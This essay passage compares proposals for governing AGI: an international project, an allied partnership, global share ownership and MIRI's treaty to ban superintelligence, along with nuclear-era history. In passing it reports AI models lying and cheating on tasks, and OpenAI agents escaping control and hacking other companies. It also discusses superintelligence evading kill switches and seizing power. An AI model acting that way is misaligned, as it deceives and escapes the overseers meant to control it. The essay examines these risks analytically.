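- 10% for all countries in good standing, meaning those that do not train frontier models without permission or attack members
- 23% for later members and private investors, though companies and individuals would get no votes

The voting shares would be fixed because AGI might let a country multiply its population very quickly, with digital citizens or with artificial wombs and robot nannies. Under one person, one vote, the country that grew fastest could take over. The shares would be weighted because one country, one vote would give each of about 100 small countries at least a hundred times as much power per person as the United States. Forethought admits that the two rules are in tension, since shares that start proportionate could become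 wildly disproportionate as populations change.

The arrangement would also be temporary. Nobody knows how to design a government for a world with superintelligence, and people will be better at it once they have had time to think and can ask the AI for help. The draft therefore requires a permanent agreement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner.

The comparison with satellites is weakest here. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could expect to bargain from a better position later. An American lead in AGI might grow instead, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States would then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. If the talks failed, the interim treaty would presumably stay in force and the United States would keep its majority.

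#### How much control the allies would have

Under these rules the United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as which principles to train into the AI, when to deploy it and when to release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

Forethought argues that a coalition is safer partly because few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. But the United States would hold 52% of the votes, so the median vote would always be American. The protection has to come from the rules on major decisions, and the two-thirds rule might not provide it. Suppose companies bought the whole 23% and countries outside the project could not vote their 10%. Unless the treaty fixed the American percentage of votes as well as of shares,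 the United States would then have 52/67 of the votes, or about 78%, and would meet the threshold by itself. It would still need the founders' consent, but the draft treaty leaves out that condition.

A government ready to seize the project would ignore the votes, so Forethought adds physical checks. Half of the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights, divide them among the founders and require six founders to unlock them. These checks are probably the most valuable parts of the plan, since they would let the allies stop the United States without persuading it. They would work best early on. Encryption stops protecting the weights once someone has unlocked them for use, and a superintelligence that secretly served one government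 might find a way around the kill switches.

Sharing control among more countries would also add bureaucracy and give spies more opportunities, and a slow or incompetent project might fall behind or lose control of its AI. Forethought tentatively thinks a shared project is the best feasible option, but is unsure whether it would be better than well-regulated private development, which would concentrate power less.

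Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarizes a companion note that proposes a narrower ban on outside work. The ban would cover only the most dangerous abilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and companies could still build other things, such as forecasting tools. Companies would prefer this, but the note acknowledges that it may not be technically feasible. A model that is good at programming and mathematics is likely to be good at AI research too.

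### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reaches a shared project by smaller steps. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes four institutions, each of which could exist without the ones after it:

1. Governments at home require risk assessments, and eventually approval, before large training runs.
2. An international agency checks that each country enforces such rules, much as inspectors check civilian nuclear programs.
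3. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that pass these checks may import the most advanced AI chips.
4. The United States and its allies train frontier models together, in partnership with the companies.

The partnership would start with one pilot model and grow only if that went well. It would buy each new generation of chips first, perhaps exclusively, and pass them on once it had moved to the next. Companies could still build smaller models, and no one would have to outlaw large ones. The scheme assumes that frontier AI needs huge numbers of chips from very few manufacturers, and Belfield accepts that large improvements in algorithms would weaken it.

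Belfield ranks the partnership against a private project and a national one on seven properties:

| Property | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Avoiding rivalry, keeping the peace and preventing misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

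These rankings are Belfield's own judgments, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate. Adding up all seven puts the allied project well ahead, with the private and national projects tied. But feasibility should count for more than one property among seven, because a project can't have any of the other six unless it happens.

Belfield gives the allies less control than Forethought does, to make the project more feasible. He expects that the American government would make the decisions and notify or consult its allies, because any real voting system risks gridlock or the United States being outvoted. Allies could complain or leave, which gives them some influence while the United States needs their money, chips and researchers, but perhaps none afterwards. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and the Americans then denied them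 access to the bomb. An ally that wanted to avoid a repeat would do better to insist on the kill switches that Forethought proposes.

### Spreading ownership through shares

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes sharing ownership of the companies that build AGI instead of running a shared project. Anyone in the world could buy stock in them, including foreign governments, even rivals, up to perhaps 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalize them. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo", though the present is an imperfect version of it, and proposes it without much conviction. Anthropic's public share sale in November 2026 brought the present a little closer to this model.

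The main attraction of Bostrom's proposal for an internationally owned company is that it relies on property law, which is old and well tested, while a treaty organization for AGI would be new. It could also start at once. If rich and powerful people in many countries owned shares, they would lose money if a government seized the company, so they would resist. Bostrom would make seizure harder by placing some data centers abroad and giving foreign governments cryptographic keys. Each government would regularly send signed messages, and the data centers would shut down if too few arrived. With nine governments and a minimum of four messages, six governments would have to withhold their messages to stop the computers.

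Bostrom also argues that share ownership would be fairer than nationalization. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction p of the world's people share something equally and the rest get nothing, the coefficient is 1 − p. Americans are 4.2% of the world's people, so equal ownership among them would give a coefficient of about 0.96. The coefficient for world stock ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

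By the same formula, a project that gave every citizen of Forethought's nine founding countries an equal stake would score about 0.91, so Bostrom's argument works against nationalization but not against a coalition. Stock ownership is also a poor guide to control. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others a thousand. A founder whose thousand-vote shares made up 1% of the stock would control 91% of the votes if everyone else held one-vote shares. Bostrom says votes should ideally be widely spread too, but founders who agree to sell shares usually want to keep control.

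It is harder to say what would protect the shareholders. A president whose AI had replaced the officials who enforce court rulings could ignore the investors, and a chief executive with an obedient superintelligence could ignore both the investors and the president. Bostrom means his model for the period before full superintelligence, and he accepts that rapid progress might require very close ties between the company and the government, possibly a public-private partnership. The company might then closely resemble Belfield's project, except that it would be listed on a stock exchange.

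### Would the United States share control?

The main reason for the United States to share control is to gain resources it would otherwise lack. Forethought lists money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, sell them to China or start a rival project, as Europe did in aircraft with Airbus. Forethought concedes that such threats are far outside what anyone would now consider, but thinks governments would act differently if they believed they were about to lose all their power. Belfield is more doubtful about a rival project, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection against China. The allies' leverage also fades once the United States has all the chips it needs.

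A president who expected an intelligence explosion would have the strongest reason to want secure supplies, but also to keep the resulting AI for himself. One who thought AI was only as important as electricity might agree to share the costs, and might not notice how much power depended on the voting rules. The allies' best chance may therefore be an early agreement with a president who underestimates AI, although Forethought thinks a shared project is more likely if American leaders take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously.

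#### What Trump said in the autumn of 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a three-day summit in Washington in late September 2026. According to the official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with an exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

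On the day Xi returned to Beijing, Trump ruled out going much further, telling reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Officials still discussed AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' next meeting, according to unnamed sources cited in The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). But at that meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

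An incident channel is useful, but it falls far short of joint ownership. A project that included China as a full partner was therefore unrealistic at the end of 2026. Trump was talking about China, so his words do not strictly rule out a project with allies, but his reason applies to them too. If a leader gains nothing by opening up, that is as true with Japan as with China. A president who rejects global rules would also be very unlikely to sign a treaty that let four foreign governments block the release of an American model.

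Intelsat is a fair counterexample to Trump's reasoning. The United States had a large lead in satellites too, but it chose to share because it wanted something it couldn't get alone. Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories might give it a similar reason to share today, if the Dutch and Taiwanese governments were willing to bargain with them.

#### How China might react

Forethought would encourage China to join, but not as a founder. It leaves Taiwan off the list of founders partly to make joining easier for China. If China stayed outside but stopped training frontier models, it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Forethought offers these benefits to outsiders because a country that expects to come under foreign rule might steal the model weights, cut corners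 on safety or bomb the data centers.

Half of the 10% for countries in good standing would be divided equally among them and half by population, so China would receive only slightly less than 1% of the shares, without a vote. In return, it would give up an AI industry whose best models are only months behind the American ones. Bostrom's 20% would be a much better deal, although he doesn't expect share ownership alone to make rivals abandon their own projects at present.

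Belfield would keep China out altogether because of the risk of espionage. He thinks a rival that cannot win the race can only accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or threaten escalating measures such as cyberattacks and strikes. An allied project might frighten China less than an American one, since it would be hard to secretly persuade several governments to launch a surprise attack. The partners would also have to tell each other about their training runs, and they could pass some of that information on to Beijing.

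This would reassure China about what the project was doing, but not about what it could do later. A promise to respect Chinese sovereignty is credible while China can retaliate. If the project became able to disarm every other military, as Forethought fears, China would have only the project's good will to rely on. Chinese leaders who accepted Forethought's argument would have good reason to keep their program going. The coalition would still be in a race, and might have to use up the lead it had hoped to devote to safety.

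In its overview of the series, Forethought describes a fallback in case nobody reaches an agreement in advance. When AI crossed certain thresholds of ability, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other nations to draft treaties. The thresholds would have to be low enough that every country was still vulnerable to the others' threats, and high enough that political leaders took the danger seriously. Even with suitable thresholds, a month is very short. The interim agreements on Intelsat took two years, although they dealt with a much simpler technology and left out the Soviet Union.

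## The case for allowing nobody to build it, governments included

Forethought's plan for a shared project assumes that people can make AGI do what they intend. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to do this with superintelligence, and that it therefore hardly matters who owns it. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a treaty to stop every company and government from building superintelligence.

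### Why the owner would not matter

Developers create an AI model with an automated training process that adjusts billions of weights until the model performs well, rather than writing its behavior line by line. Nobody can read the weights well enough to know what goals the model has. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that developers cannot even stop current models from lying to users or cheating on tasks. A developer whose chatbot misbehaves can try again, but might not get a second attempt with an AI that outwits everyone. Such an AI might kill people to keep them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

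If that is right, a well-meaning owner is no safer than a wicked one. On the book's website, *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* argues that an AI doesn't acquire its preferences from whoever happens to be closest to it. Yudkowsky and Soares rate AI developers below the operators of Chernobyl, who neglected their safety manual but at least had one, and whose reactor was well understood. On this view, neither a democracy nor a dictator would gain anything by winning the race. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

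Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make a more moderate version of the argument. They think a state that races for superintelligence could lose the race, start a war, or lose control of the AI. A state that kept control might end up ruling the others, while an AI that escaped might rule every state. They don't treat these outcomes as certain. They want the United States to put safety first and avoid provoking China, which does not yet appear determined to race.

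How much the owner matters depends on how likely a loss of control is. Call that chance q, and suppose it is the same for everyone. Suppose a government that kept control would create a permanent tyranny 30% of the time, and a company 20% of the time. The total risk of losing control or creating a tyranny is then q + 0.3(1 − q) for the government and q + 0.2(1 − q) for the company. If q is 95%, the risks are 96.5% and 96%, so the choice of owner barely matters. If q is 10%, they are 37% and 28%, so it matters a lot. A careful owner might also have a lower q than a careless one, but Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss this because they think nobody is anywhere near competent enough for care to help.

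Few experts are so pessimistic. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can still want a ban, because that risk is intolerable, but can't also say that it doesn't matter who owns the AI. Scher and colleagues mostly rely on the weaker argument that the risk is too high to accept, which I think is more likely to persuade governments.

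The incidents of 2026 give the pessimists some support. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack had escaped control inside the company in May, about two months before they began hacking other companies. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and the public learned in August that it was much worse than the first announcements implied. So a leading company can lose control of its agents for weeks before outsiders find out. That doesn't prove control is impossible, and these agents were far from superintelligent. But a government laboratory would presumably have used the same training methods, and nothing in the episode suggests that officials would have done better.

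Some researchers hope AI will solve the problem by doing the safety research itself. Scher and colleagues answer that early AGIs may not be good enough to do this research quickly, and that more capable ones would be dangerous before anyone had solved the problem.

### How MIRI compares the strategies

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI's technical governance team, compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In a halt, governments build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI everywhere (an "off switch"), then use them. In a US national project, the US government races to build superintelligence, much as Aschenbrenner predicts. Under a light touch, companies stay in charge. Under a threat of sabotage, the great powers keep each other's AI weak by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far ahead.

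| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

On these ratings, a national project beats private development only on misuse, because it could keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Barnett and Scher list seven ways it could fail:

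1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or rogue states anyway.
3. Rivals go to war to stop the project.
4. Progress stalls for lack of chips or ideas.
5. The AI escapes human control.
6. The AI gives no decisive military advantage, perhaps because nuclear deterrence still works.
7. Someone uses the AI to seize power, or officials are too afraid of abuse to use it at all.

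The project has to avoid all seven. If it had a 90% chance of avoiding each one, independently, it would succeed about 48% of the time, and with 80% chances, about 21%. But a treaty also needs many things to go right. The United States and China have to agree, inspectors have to find the chips, other countries have to comply, and all this has to last for decades.

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and they make a halt look better than it is because they describe one that is already working. Barnett and Scher mention how hard a halt would be to achieve only in a separate list of drawbacks. So they ask governments to build the off switch now, even if governments disagree about when to use it. They also see one advantage in a national project. It would leave fewer developers, so the government could more easily stop them all if it decided that its own strategy was too dangerous.

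### What the treaty would ban

MIRI's proposal has gone through several versions. Yudkowsky and Soares issued *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* with their book, and Scher and colleagues published a fuller version in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the same fifteen articles and numerical limits.

Every country that joined would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. Since nobody can tell beforehand how capable a model will be, the limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

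- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the training run in person, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

The limit on further training of existing models is 10²³ operations. These limits are tight. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, four times the legal maximum for a new model. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not improve them much.

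To enforce the limits, governments would control the chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so breaking the law with a small unmonitored cluster would be very slow. Private owners could keep their chips, but inspectors, cameras and power meters would monitor how they were used, and operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't verify. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced ones.

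The treaty would also require countries to ban research on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on more efficient AI chips, including publishing and teaching it. Scher and colleagues dislike this but think it is unavoidable, because better methods would let people build dangerous models with fewer chips.

#### How governments would deal with violations

The United States and China would form an executive council, which other countries might join later. The council would oversee a technical body that monitors chips and adjusts the limits. A country suspected of cheating would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's request. If it was cheating, other countries could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. They would have to explain the attack publicly and stop once the danger was over. The same measures could be used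 against countries that never signed. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and give up its large chip clusters.

Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition of rivals against a common threat. But the council acts only by consensus, so China or the United States could block a surprise inspection on its own territory, and neither could easily get the council to find the other in violation. They would have to rely on the inspectors already stationed at declared facilities, on whistleblowers and on their own spies. If those found a secret project, the only remedy left would be to attack a nuclear power. Signatories would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but it is hard to believe that either country would keep that promise after a strike on its own data centers. The "low" rating for war therefore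 seems optimistic.

### Whether a ban would make governments too powerful

A state that can find every large cluster of chips, inspect its use and punish researchers for publishing has a lot of power. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. Frontier AI needs enormous numbers of specialized chips, so a ban would not have to intrude on ordinary people more than nuclear nonproliferation does, if governments act soon. They add that the treaty would bind governments too.

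For the chips, the comparison is fair. Very few people own 16 H100s, and inspecting data centers is not so different from inspecting reactors.

It is much less fair for research. The companies that build leading models employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, and about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Under the draft, officials could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in their organizations. Scher and colleagues find precedents in American law, which restricts some nuclear information from the moment anyone thinks of it. But AI know-how is far more widespread than that information.

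The chip controls are milder than the research ban, but they also depend on it if the overall ban is to last decades. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. If the research ban slowed progress to a quarter of that pace, the controls would last about 17 years. Otherwise governments would have to keep lowering the limits until they were inspecting home computers, which Scher and colleagues call morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

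The reply is also weaker now than when the draft was written. The draft concentrates on training because in August 2025 existing models did not clearly seem able to speed up AI research very much. Scher and colleagues warned that if they could, governments would have to control how people use models, which would be more invasive. Judging by METR's report on Anthropic, models could speed up AI research considerably by November 2026. A treaty signed now would probably need those controls on use, and would have to deal with capable models whose weights are already on private computers around the world.

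Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the treaty, but think the alternative is worse because a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of the world. This reply doesn't fit well with the claim that nobody could control a superintelligence. It makes more sense as an answer to skeptics, who are told that an uncontrollable superintelligence will kill us and that even a controllable one may let its owners rule us. That is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't rule out letting several regulated companies build the technology with safeguards. Barnett and Scher themselves give the halt and the light touch the same middling rating on lock-in, and call central control of computing power a major risk of authoritarianism.

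A ban would give officials much less power than a state monopoly, though. They could police AI but would not have superintelligence, and foreign inspectors would be watching them. The main danger is that the governments inspecting each other might cooperate. Washington and Beijing could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent and grant exceptions to the limits, perhaps for a project of their own. The ban also would not stop a government from using existing models for surveillance or to replace officials who might refuse orders.

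### Whether states would sign and comply

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people began signing a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", according to *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*. The draft treaty supports his objection, because far fewer people would want to sign up to airstrikes and a ban on teaching.

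Governments showed more interest in restraint in 2026, and several leaders called for it at the United Nations in September. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed this for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but wanted practical solutions. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning. MIRI suggests smaller first steps, such as secure channels between American and Chinese officials and advance notice of large training runs. Trump and Xi agreed in September on an incident channel, which resembles one of these steps. But Trump rejected global rules in November, and even Amodei, who wants to slow down, calls a general pause infeasible.

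A country that did sign might cheat. In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) thinks any such treaty would be unstable because a country that secretly built a cooperative superintelligence would gain so much. He proposes a public agreement that cheaters should lose more than they gained, partly to guide a future superintelligence on how to treat whoever broke the rules to build it. This would deter only a leader who expected the AI to care about the agreement.

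A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense research institute, argues more simply that states should comply because none of them benefits if anyone builds a technology that nobody can control. This may persuade leaders who believe it, but a leader who thinks there is a 90% chance of controlling the technology may still be tempted to build it. The treaty therefore has to be able to catch violations by leaders who reject the argument.

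Governments could probably enforce a ban, at least for a while. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data center with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000, but are unsure about 1,000. Running at half speed, 1,000 hidden chips would pass the legal limit in 12 days and reach 10²⁵ operations in almost four months. That would break the treaty but gain the cheater little, since about 30 models had already passed that mark by 2025. Reaching 10²⁶ would take more than three years with 1,000 chips, or four months with 10,000. Secret advances in algorithms are a bigger worry, because a small team could make them without a large building.

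Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* warns that a Western ban would drive research to China, rogue states and criminals. MIRI largely agrees if China doesn't join the ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that even a joint pause with China would last perhaps a couple of years unless the two countries enforced it on everyone else.

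### What a ban would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the United States' lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets. They would keep existing models available and encourage specialized ones for medicine and science. That would preserve some of the benefits, but probably not the largest ones, which people hope to get from AI that can do any kind of research.

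A long ban could lead to many deaths that AI would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in 300 million preventable deaths, equal to 3.75% of a world population of 8 billion, and a thirty-year delay would result in 900 million, or about 11%. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, and thinks a ban would remove all of it, should favor the ten-year ban but narrowly reject the thirty-year one. Counting future generations would favor the thirty-year ban too, because extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a delay would only make some of them wait for the benefits.

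Scher and colleagues think even five years of a treaty might reduce the risk substantially, but they want one that can last for decades because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. They would consider lifting it once researchers had a long record of solving such problems and an internationally monitored project was ready to proceed cautiously. Governments would then have to agree on who controlled that project, and they would still have many of the disagreements they have now.

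## How far the nuclear precedent carries over

Governments have had to decide once before who should own a technology that could destroy them. Rebecca Gibbons, who studies nuclear nonproliferation, observes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that analysts have compared AI to electricity, contact with aliens and at least fifty other things, but that the comparison with nuclear weapons has become the dominant one. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, three months after the congressional commission on China had asked for a similar program.

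People who want a state monopoly on AI correctly point out that no company owns an atomic bomb, and people who distrust governments correctly reply that governments have built tens of thousands of them. The absence of privately owned bombs is a weaker argument for a monopoly on AI than it looks, mainly because uranium is much easier to control than software.

### Why international control failed

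In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that atomic weapons were destructive on an unprecedented scale, that there could be no adequate defense against them, and that no single nation could keep them to itself. The State Department then asked five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control the weapons. They answered after seven weeks in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Historians usually call it *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee above the consultants, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

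The consultants unanimously rejected the obvious plan, which was to outlaw atomic bombs and send inspectors to check. Producing atomic energy for peaceful purposes involves much of the same work as building bombs, so a country's neighbors would have only its word that it would stop short of making them. They might then start secret programs of their own out of fear.

The inspectors would also have a miserable job. One type of uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 of them, who would have to keep track of scientists, and probably students, as well as instruments. They would need to know as much as the people they inspected, because nobody can look for a method they have never heard of. Barnard and colleagues doubted that anyone so well qualified would want the work. Unknown methods are even more troubling for a treaty on AI, since a cheater's main secret might be a better algorithm.

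The consultants instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run the uranium mines and the dangerous plants. Countries and companies could do the other nuclear work. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. If a country seized the ones on its territory, everyone would have a clear warning, and other countries would still have plants on their own territory. Forethought's proposal to put half of a shared AI project's data centers outside the United States follows similar reasoning.

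All this relied on uranium being the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction. The consultants admitted that the problem would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added to the plan specific penalties for violations and insisted that no country could use its UN veto to escape them, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history. The consultants had deliberately avoided both subjects. The United States would eliminate its bombs only once the Authority could ensure that no other state could build one, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains.

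The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. It abstained when the UN's atomic commission voted on the plan on December 31, 1946, arguing that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The Department of Energy's *international control* calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

Baruch's additions probably made agreement less likely, but the order of the steps was a deeper problem. The Soviet Union would have had to submit its uranium to foreign control while the United States still had bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would be in a favorable position because the existing plants were on its soil. That advantage helped sell the plan in Washington, but it also gave Stalin a good reason to refuse. He was also running a crash program to build a bomb, so a more generous offer might have failed too.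 A country that leads in AI would have the same trouble persuading a rival to stop, and Chinese AI companies are much closer behind than the Soviet Union was in 1946.

### The American monopoly

While the diplomats argued, Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The act made a civilian Atomic Energy Commission the sole owner of all fissile material in the country, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and of every plant that could produce enough of it for a bomb. Laboratories could keep facilities too small to produce that much. Companies could operate the Commission's plants under contract, with frequent inspections, and the Commission had to support private research. *Nuclear Power*, a law review article, describes the result as a government monopoly over the heart of nuclear technology.

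The US government could easily create a nuclear monopoly in 1946 because it had paid for the industry. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project from the Army, and hardly any private owners had to give anything up. A similar law for AI would have to take models away from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have investors and paying customers. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 promised just compensation to anyone who already owned fissile material. If Congress made the same promise to AI companies, OpenAI's shareholders alone could ask for hundreds of billions of dollars.

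Congress acknowledged in the Act that nobody could yet tell how civilian atomic energy would affect society. Supporters of a monopoly on AI can therefore cite atomic energy as a case in which legislators took control early and relaxed it once they knew more.

By 1954 the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device, so extreme secrecy had lost much of its purpose, and the United States needed allies. *Atomic Energy Acts* recounts that the Republicans, who had long supported private ownership of nuclear facilities, had also won the presidency. Congress opened its new Atomic Energy Act by declaring that atomic energy had peaceful as well as military uses. Companies could now own reactors under license, although the government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years.

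The government never gave up its monopoly on nuclear bombs. It could separate them from power stations because the uranium in an ordinary power reactor isn't enriched enough to explode like a bomb. Nobody has found such a clear dividing line for AI, as Forethought's trouble with its narrower ban on outside work shows.

### What state control achieved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. The consultants had expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years, but it took less than three and a half. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had helped by giving Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied.

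Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964, India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but experts generally believe it has had them since the late 1960s. With the United States and Russia, that makes nine nuclear states. South Africa also built six bombs and later dismantled them.

Nine is far fewer than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, probably helped prevent this, as did American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own bombs. Los Alamos National Laboratory traces part of today's nuclear safeguards system to Baruch's failed plan.

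No private group has built a nuclear bomb, though at least one tried. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo bought a sheep station in Australia in 1993 and looked for uranium there. It failed to build a bomb but made the nerve gas sarin, which it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people. Governments had banned both weapons. The main difference was that sarin requires neither a rare material nor an enormous plant.

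The law may have done little to keep companies from building their own nuclear bombs. A bomb is expensive to make and only governments would buy one, so companies would have had little reason to build one even if Congress had allowed it. They have a strong reason to build advanced AI, so a government that wanted to stop them would have to work much harder.

State control also did not stop governments from competing with each other. By the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads, nearly all of them American or Soviet, even though both governments had a monopoly within their own borders.

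### Accidents and false alarms

On March 1, 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected an explosion of about 6 megatons but got 15, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium in the bomb would react. The fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The scientists were among the best in the world and had a government's resources.

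The United States came close to a much worse accident on January 24, 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each more than 200 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. One came down on its parachute and went through most of the steps that lead to an explosion. A government weapons-safety engineer concluded in a 1969 memo that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The public did not see the memo until 2013.

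False alarms were just as dangerous. On November 9, 1979, screens at American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter planes took off before officers established that satellites and radars had detected no missiles. A training scenario had somehow got into the live warning system.

The Soviet Union had its own scare on September 26, 1983, when a new satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The system had misidentified sunlight on clouds as rocket engines.

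The absence of nuclear war in the 77 years since a second country got the bomb is only weak evidence that governments are fairly good at handling such weapons. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the world would still have had a 46% chance of getting through 77 years without one (0.99⁷⁷). If the yearly chance had been 0.1%, the figure would be 93%. The peaceful record is only about twice as likely on the second assumption as on the first, so we can't use it to judge with any confidence which is closer to the truth.

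Only states have owned nuclear weapons, so we can't know from the record whether private owners would have done better. Under that state monopoly, some accidents nearly killed huge numbers of people, and governments kept the details from the public for decades.

### The president's sole authority

The US president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch, even to start a war, and can give the order from anywhere on Earth. An aide follows with a briefcase known as the "football", and the president carries a card, the "biscuit", to prove their identity. According to Gibbons, polls indicate that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to make the decision.

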